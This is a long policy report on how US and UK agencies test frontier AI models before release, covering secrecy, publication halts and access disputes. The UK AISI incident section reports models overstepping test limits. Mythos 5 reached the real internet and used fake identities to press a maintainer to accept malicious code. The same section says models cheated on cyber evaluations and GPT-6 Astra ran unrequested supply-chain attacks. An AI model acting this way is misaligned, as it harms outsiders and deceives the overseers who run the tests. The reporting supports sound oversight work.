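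Later in September, Protect Democracy and the government agreed to narrow the request to the framework, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information about software flaws. On 2 November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce key documents despite that agreement.

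The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, gave its refusal in a letter dated 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the letter and its index. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, claiming that it could not separate out anything fit for release.

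The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions:

- Exemption 1, for classified information. The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- Exemption 3, for information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- Exemption 5, for privileged government documents, including internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

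The first claim is hard to reconcile with events in August. When asked about the framework, a White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The next day, officials showed the text to company staff, who should have needed security clearances if it was already classified. Officials may have classified it afterwards. Or only part of it may be sensitive, in which case a court could reasonably ask why they can't release the rest.

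The other two claims have weaknesses too. The 2015 act mainly protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, but officials wrote this document themselves. Courts don't usually let agencies treat a policy they have adopted as an internal deliberation, though the protection for communications with the president might be stronger. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them when it published its account on 6 November.

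The index lists 28 messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government was therefore clearing partners more than five weeks before it finished the framework. It withheld the partners' names partly because they came from confidential customer lists, so developers apparently propose partners from among their own customers. The index describes no record as containing GOLD EAGLE's terms.

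### What secrecy protects

The administration has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could avoid review by tuning its model to score just below it. Test questions also lose their value once they leak, because the answers can end up in a model's training data. Criminals could use a list of trusted partners to find out which organisations had an unreleased model with advanced hacking skills, and stealing it from a small partner might be much easier than stealing it from the developer. Developers would also hesitate to submit their customer lists if a competitor could obtain them with a records request.

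These reasons apply to the benchmark, the partners' names and some of the security arrangements, but much less to how long the government keeps a model, whether a developer may review a report, or who may warn the public. NIST and the Energy Department have published template terms on review and publication without revealing any tests. The White House has also been more open about a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting in December, the White House published the dates by which the signatories had agreed to hire auditors and convene board committees.

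Critics can therefore argue for more disclosure without showing that everything should be public. Tech Policy Press compared the order with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect because findings from AI tests, unlike crash test results, could help someone do the harm being tested for, such as attacking a network. Publishing the procedure for reviewing models wouldn't create that risk.

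### Two proposals for reform

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Mingyan Liu, would keep the order and add outside checks. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess the models. These centres are nonprofits that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

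The centres are a sensible choice for classified work because they already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. But the four that Liu names already work for the agencies they would be checking, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. They might well catch a badly designed test, but would be less likely to tell Congress that the director had made a bad decision for political reasons. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days, which Liu considers manageable.

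Her second idea, which is cheaper and probably more useful, is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company, for example, could then find out whether it qualified without knowing anything secret. Neither idea alone would determine who may publish a test result.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would put oversight under a civilian framework set by law. Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. The bill's main requirements include independent audits, incident reporting and model cards, and they vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing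 organisations to check developers' work and could revoke a licence if the checks proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach.

The bill would fill the gap in incident reporting that Axios' sources described. It would also legally require developers to undergo the checks, which would no longer depend on an invitation to the White House. However, a licensed private auditor may know little about what foreign intelligence services can do, so the NSA's tests would still be useful. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The public's access to an auditor's worst findings would depend on the bill's confidentiality terms.

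The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its referral to House committees on the day it was introduced.

### The water-plant finding under the framework

If the developer plans to supply its trusted partners one month before public release, the government's 30 days would begin two months before release, when the testers in the invented case receive the model. If they received a near-final version with its safeguards intact, it might refuse to attack the simulated plant, in which case there would be no finding to disclose.

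If the attack succeeded, the NSA would know. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency probably would too, because the order gives it a role in both the benchmark and the designation. The order doesn't mention the Environmental Protection Agency. The developer would normally expect to be told, but the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate", and the details may be classified.

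A separate provision of the order calls for officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, including "local utilities", get access to cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered models. A water company could therefore become a trusted partner, but it would receive the model, not the government's test results, and the order doesn't require anyone to tell the company about the attack.

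A large utility with a good security team might use the model to examine its own network and find the weakness. A small one probably wouldn't have the staff. It might never even be considered, since the names come from developers' customer lists. A utility that found the weakness might have signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, and would then have to check whether it could warn a neighboring plant.

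The clearinghouse would be a better route. Its job under the order is to validate software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes, so it could tell the maker of the controllers what was wrong without naming the AI model. This would work if the attack relied on a fault in the controllers' software. If the model got in because plants had connected their office networks to their pumps, there would be no patch to distribute, and somebody would have to advise each plant to change its network.

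Allied governments can't count on being told anything. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, it was unclear in August whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The request to hold models back from Britain suggests that even a close ally may have to wait.

The public would probably have to rely on the developer for information. The order does not require a public report, and the nondisclosure requirements restrict what the testers can say about the model. The developer could describe its own tests in its system card, but it would need the government's permission to mention the attack if it had learned of it only from a classified assessment.

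## The 2026 order to stop publishing test results

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The newspaper cited unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. No text of the instruction is public, and the officials may never have written it down.

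Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a developer asked for the halt. Even if a developer consents to publication, the laboratory's superiors can evidently forbid it.

### What kind of instruction it was

The Journal's sources said that public reports would pause while the government implemented the executive order, but that CAISI would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. A July article in Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, cites two people familiar with the centre's role who confirmed that the testing had continued.

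The executive order does not ban CAISI's reports. Cairncross works in the White House, while CAISI's staff answer through NIST to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The instruction therefore probably needed Lutnick to agree, or at least not to object. The Commerce Department can decide not to publish its own staff's work, whether the developer signed a CRADA or an MOU, so the officials didn't need to classify anything or claim that the findings belonged to a developer.

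A clause in which a developer permits CAISI to publish wouldn't have helped, because it only removes the developer's objection. The agreement would have to require the government to publish, and the developer would have to care enough to enforce it.

The order doesn't override the Freedom of Information Act, because an instruction not to publish isn't one of the act's exemptions. If a journalist requested a finished report, the department would still need an exemption to withhold it, though it would probably find several that apply.

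The halt may also have been related to a rivalry inside the administration. According to Gizmodo, the Journal called the executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

### What NIST has published since

CAISI finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 only the week before. NIST updated the Kimi K3 assessment's page on 12 August.

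So either the halt never covered Chinese models or officials made an exception for them. The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", though that may be true of the months after August. The centre also helped write the October guidance on AI agents.

NIST does not appear to have published any report on an American developer's unreleased model since the halt. Its last such report, on OpenAI's o1, came out in December 2024, almost eighteen months before the Journal's story, so these reports had already stopped appearing before the instruction.

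CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does include results for American models. The centre tested three of them for comparison, with their system-level safeguards switched off but their trained refusals left in place. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected companies and organisations because of its hacking skills. During the halt, CAISI could therefore still publish how well a restricted American model attacked software without its system-level safeguards.

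The developers must have agreed to supply these versions, but the report doesn't show whether they also approved publishing the scores. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment is less specific, comparing the Chinese model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them or explaining the omission.

### What in a report could help an attacker

The Journal linked the halt to growing concern that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to be careful with the models, but whether it justifies withholding a report depends on what the report contains.

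A working exploit or the exact wording of a jailbreak would help an attacker. A detailed description of the testers' methods might also help, because a criminal could copy the software and prompts that got the best performance out of a model. Even the questions used in biology tests are sensitive. An exact danger threshold would help a developer avoid review more than it would help an attacker.

CAISI already left most of this out of its reports. The GLM-5.2 report describes its biology test in two sentences and gives none of the questions. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so nobody could use the scores to find the model that knows most about weapons.

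A harder case is a result that helps criminals choose a model. For example, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exploit-development tasks. But anyone can download the model and find this out in an afternoon, and CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The warning probably helps businesses deciding whether to use the model more than it helps criminals.

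An attacker probably couldn't use the fact that a test took place, a broad statement of capability, or an account of the test's limits. The Kimi K3 assessment includes all three, and a company's security manager can use them, but they don't tell an intruder which step to take first. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that the simulation had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberately built route to the end.

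Publication also lets outsiders check the work. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report, which doesn't explain the difference.

NIST kept publishing reports on models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. This fits badly with the concern about misuse, because if broad results helped attackers, those reports would be the most dangerous to publish. Withholding results on unreleased American models would make more sense if the aim was to stop foreign governments from learning how far ahead American developers were, or to protect the developers' plans, but the published accounts don't give either reason.

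A pause of a few weeks would be easier to justify. In June, officials were about to set a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, and CAISI's public scores on similar tests might have revealed roughly where it was. Officials may also have wanted one procedure for all agencies. But the White House says it finished its framework for early access by 1 August, so these reasons are now weaker. Nobody has announced that the pause is over.

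### The replies

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He apparently believed that the halt covered such work. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its mission alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Four days later, his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented the letter more bluntly, as a call to "resume publishing".

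Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports, the departure of two directors, and the removal of documentation of the testing agreements. Transformer had reported that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

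Khanna also complained that CAISI's recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan directs the centre to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either. Fear of misuse doesn't explain this, because knowing that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points can't help anyone attack a network. But it isn't clear that the White House ordered the omission. The centre is small and may have dropped the subject to save time.

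Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. No reply to him or to Budd appears to be public.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its restrictions on access to advanced models. They asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CAISI could divide its test reports the same way, publishing the broad findings and putting the attack methods in a classified annex.

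According to Gizmodo, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's story, so it wasn't responding to the halt, though its call is sometimes mentioned alongside these letters. The call suggests that at least one large developer wanted the centre to have more support when officials were about to restrict it.

The administration has said very little. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success", but she did not confirm the halt or give a reason for it.

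### Leadership, money and the White House

The centre was in a poor position to resist the instruction. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July. Khanna's letter says in one paragraph that Fall resigned and in another that he was "ousted", while the Associated Press says he resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the centre's acting director since.

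Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The new name may matter less than the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. The four officials named to lead the force come from intelligence, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department.

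On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) revealed that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story relies on two anonymous former government officials and doesn't identify the office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

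Both could happen. The informality is itself a problem. A written order leaves a document that Congress or a court can ask for, but if a White House official suggests by phone that a paragraph be cut, outsiders may never learn that the paragraph existed.

CAISI has little formal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Transformer notes that Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, though Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder to abolish or underfund, but a future official could still order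 it to stop publishing unless Congress also required it to publish.

Findings kept inside the government may not affect its decisions much. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the Commerce Department blocked them in June, and that its results had little influence on the decision. A tester with no power over a model's release loses much of its remaining influence if it can't make its findings public.

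### Whether the developer can publish instead

The reported instruction applied to CAISI, and the accounts don't mention a similar one to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both described CAISI's findings on their websites in September 2025. A developer could do so again unless its agreement forbids it or officials have classified the result. The agreements are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they forbid it. The executive order also allows the White House framework to impose its own nondisclosure terms. Neither side has to release the results of a review under that framework, or even confirm that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

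The early evidence isn't encouraging. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. Anthropic released its models in the same week as the Journal's story, so it had probably finished its card before the halt could affect what it included. OpenAI's card is better evidence, but CAISI may have found nothing new, or tested too late. Transformer attributes the difference to UK AISI being better at finding vulnerabilities. When a card leaves out CAISI, readers can't tell which of these happened.

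### The water-plant finding during the halt

Suppose CAISI had made the water-plant finding in July 2026, two months before an American developer planned to release the model. CAISI could still have shared the finding with the developer and other agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but it could not have published a report, even one the developer had read and approved.

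If Kimi K3 had carried out the same attack, the public would probably have heard about it. CAISI and UK AISI could have reported how many steps the model completed and how often it reached the controllers, as they did for the simulated corporate network. The plants would have the same weakness either way, but their operators would learn of it from NIST only if the model was Chinese.

The halt, as the Journal described it, applies to public reports, so it wouldn't prevent CAISI from privately warning the maker of the controllers. But CAISI's staff have seen one director removed after four days and another leave within months, and they may have no written instruction to consult. A cautious official would probably ask the White House before calling the manufacturer, or leave the warning to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

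The developer could announce the finding itself if its agreement allowed that and the result was not classified. Customers would then learn, shortly before a launch, that the model had taken over a water plant, and no government report would confirm that the safeguards on the public version had held.

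## The UK institute's voluntary access and its dependence on Washington

While CAISI published nothing on unreleased American models, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) kept reporting on them. In September 2026 it published an unfavourable report on a model that OpenAI had let it test before release. But no law entitles UK AISI to access any model, and the companies whose models it most wants to test are American. That same month, Politico reported that the White House had asked two of these companies to withhold new models from the institute for the time being.

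### The pledges of 2023

The British government set up the institute in November 2023, at the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. It argued in the institute's founding paper that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", and that only they could run tests requiring very sensitive national security knowledge.

On the summit's second day, several countries and major developers "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing" future models, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). A company could recognise this and still withhold a particular model, or offer it for only two days.

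In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, and MPs suspected that some companies had refused. Research Professional News quoted the MPs' "major concern" about this. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee considered any refusal a breach of the summit agreement and wanted the next government to name the developers responsible.

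Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had worked with the institute to test its most capable models since the institute began in November 2023 (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

The government still hasn't named any developer that refused. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question in January 2026 about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. He said the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

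According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament in May that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, though engaging with a company does not necessarily include testing its model. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had used Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

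### Three public memoranda and the agreements behind them

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, signed memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It published all three, whereas NIST only announced its agreements. Each MOU states that it is "voluntary, not legally binding", and that it does not affect binding agreements.

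DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides that Anthropic and the institute will continue research "to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems", but it doesn't promise access to any particular model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still, providing only that cooperation "may include" developing "a new technical information sharing programme" with the institute. OpenAI described it as containing "non-binding commitments to explore" various ideas.

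The firmest wording is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months. Under it, Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange more technical information about capabilities and security risks. The MOU doesn't define "priority". It could mean access before the public, access before other testers, or quicker help from Google's engineers.

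None of the three has a clause on commercial confidentiality or on who may publish test results. The Google DeepMind text has a data clause, but it covers privacy law and personal data, so it wouldn't settle a dispute over a draft report.

Testing takes up little of these documents, which are mostly about using the companies' products and attracting investment. Google DeepMind, for example, will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The MOU states that taking part won't help or harm Google in competitions for contracts. Even so, ministers who have put a company's product into schools would have reason to dislike a damaging report on it.

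The terms of the tests must be set out elsewhere. The words "without prejudice to any binding agreements" allow for binding contracts but don't prove that any exist. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The government hasn't published those arrangements. There may also be a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind, because Isaac and Larter describe an MOU focused on safety research, including joint publications, and the published text barely covers such research.

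One term of the institute's access lets it, as a "trusted testing partner", disable developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). It can therefore work with models that have reduced safeguards, which the water-plant test would need.

### What the institute says it will publish

In its February 2024 policy, UK AISI said it would aim to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It does not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers or take responsibility for their decisions to release a model. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* adds that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates".

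The policy sets no deadline for publication and does not specify whether a developer may read a draft or what happens if the developer objects. In practice, the developer receives findings before they are published. In 2024, for example, the American and British institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before releasing a joint report.

Whether a developer can block a report may depend on who decides what counts as "proprietary". If the institute decides, the developer can keep its hidden instructions out of the report but cannot block findings just because they would hurt its reputation. If the developer decides, it could argue that everything about an unreleased model is proprietary, including the model's success rate in a hacking test.

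A developer can also influence a report less formally, because it can refuse the institute access to its next model. The institute's staff know that their work depends on the companies' goodwill, and might soften a conclusion without being threatened or asked.

If that has happened, it isn't obvious from what the institute has published. In April 2026 it reported on the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and soon afterwards it published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

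### Two unfavourable reports

The August 2026 incident report describes a test that went wrong. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the models internet access. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within an hour.

In ten of the runs, UK AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and reached the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

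UK AISI said in its technical paper that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people", according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The institute also stressed that ordinary customers don't get the models in this form.

The institute published the report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem, and named both companies. But this is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem. GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and some of its users already knew about the incident, so the institute could hardly have kept quiet. The institute was also reporting its own mistakes. Both models were already available to customers, so the report didn't threaten a launch by either company.

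UK AISI's report of 28 September is a better test, because this time the attacks took place entirely inside simulations and no outsider would have known about them if the institute had said nothing. OpenAI had given the institute GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute reported that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the target relies on, without being asked to, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

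This result appeared to conflict with OpenAI's system card for Astra, which claimed that the model was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, since a model might behave better in everyday programming but worse when given a hacking challenge without filters. But a customer who read only OpenAI's headline claim would have had a more favourable impression of Astra than one who read both results.

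The institute published 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model, a delay similar to the four weeks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Some of the finding may have come out sooner, because Forkast, a news site, mentioned it in an article that appears to date from early September. OpenAI may have approved the institute's report or may have had no right to stop it, but either way the finding became public despite embarrassing the company.

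### When a test harms outsiders

The people Mythos 5 targeted in July had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. If one of them had run the malicious code, it isn't clear who would have had to pay for the damage.

UK AISI accepted some of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. But the institute pointed out that agents also misbehaved in runs where the task was solvable, and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

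A victim could have tried to sue the British government for negligence, which the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows. The victim would have had to show that the institute owed a duty of care to strangers on the internet, and English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. A claim in the United States would also have been subject to the rules on foreign governments' immunity.

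Suing the developer might be harder, because Anthropic could say that it had supplied the model to experts, who then switched off the model's filters and connected it to the internet. The claimant could reply that the filters were only one layer of protection, and that Anthropic had trained the model that invented the fake identities. The unpublished testing agreement may determine whether Anthropic or the testers would bear the cost, for example through an indemnity. The agreement couldn't remove an outsider's right to sue, but it might affect which defendant was willing to settle.

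The institute told GitHub before publishing and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. Another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so the problem is not limited to Britain.

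The institute also said it intended to have METR, the private evaluator, conduct an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing. METR is a sensible choice, though it has worked with the institute since 2023 and tests the same companies' models. The institute then published an update on its security changes on 1 October, and on 23 October it published its own study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Neither replaces an outsider's judgement on whether the institute should have run the test that way.

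### The access dispute of 2026

In June, US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 barred foreign nationals, presumably including most of UK AISI's staff, from using the models. The controls didn't last, and the institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July. But in August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

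On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved American organisations, but not for UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Some suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's story. Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

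Parliament was meanwhile having trouble getting access to the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the Commons committee he chairs had asked in July for a meeting and got no confirmation for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne that month, acknowledging that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro, he said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

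Despite the timing, the evidence suggests that Anthropic was not punishing the institute for criticising Mythos 5 in its August report. Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, and OpenAI lent the institute Astra even though the same report had criticised GPT-5.6 Sol.

A better explanation emerged in late September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, covered a Politico report that the White House wanted to review OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before the institute tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly involved in the halt to CAISI's publications. According to Mint, a senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with its partners. The official gave the reason as "because they're American companies"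 and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

The policy doesn't necessarily conflict with the institute's early access to Astra, because American testers could have finished before British ones began. How much the policy limits British testing depends on timing. If the US government used the full 30 days that the executive order allows and the developer released the model the next day, Britain couldn't test it before release.

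On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Nobody has published the original request or the reversal, so outsiders can't tell whether any conditions remain.

The next day Narayan, by then minister for AI, confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. Argon is Google's newest leading model, and Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that those two had resumed sharing. Google had already announced Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, and his statement doesn't show whether testing began before then. Narayan said he was "very confident" of future access, but added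 that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

By 26 October, UK AISI had not listed a report on Argon among its publications.

### Would a legal right to test help?

In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In a January 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP reminded the government that it had promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

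Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cited the export controls as an example of how quickly decisions abroad can affect the availability of frontier AI. In July, British lawmakers also warned about dependence on American models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). Both warnings were about the whole country's use of AI, of which the institute's testing is a small part.

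The best argument for voluntary access is the quality of the cooperation the institute has received, such as the extensive help Anthropic gave its testers in 2025. A law could compel a company to hand over a model, but compelling its engineers to be helpful would be much harder. Developers may also be more candid with the institute because it is not a regulator and can't fine them for what it finds. They benefit too, because its testers have found flaws in their safeguards that needed fixing.

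But a voluntary system is least reliable when testing matters most, because a developer with an alarming model, or one in a hurry to launch, has the strongest reason to refuse. Parliament may not learn of the refusal. A statute could require developers to offer their most capable models for testing a fixed time before selling them in Britain. It could also settle who may publish the results and who pays for accidents.

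However, a statutory right tied to British sales probably wouldn't have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model to anyone in Britain. If the US government prohibited the export of a model, an American company would comply and, if necessary, stay out of the British market. A statutory right would therefore protect the institute much better against a reluctant company than against the US government.

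The government could get some of the benefit without legislation by publishing the standard terms of its testing agreements, as NIST did with its consortium CRADA. It could also name any developer that refuses a test, as MPs suggested in 2024. That might annoy the companies, but ministers already choose when to announce which models the institute has received.

### The water-plant finding in Britain

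UK AISI already runs a test much like the invented one, a simulation called "Cooling Tower" in which models attack industrial control systems. According to Digital Today, no model had completed it when the institute reported on GPT-5.5. A later article by Tech Jacks Solutions said Claude Mythos had completed it in about three of ten attempts, but the site couldn't confirm the figures. If the figures are right, the institute has already published a finding similar to the water-plant one about a named American model.

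So if the institute made the finding two months before release, it would probably tell the developer first, then publish the success rate after the launch and withhold the method. Before then, water companies and the maker of the controllers could be warned privately by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British organisations on cyber threats, which works with the institute. Whether those warnings could include anything confidential about the model would depend on the unpublished testing agreement.

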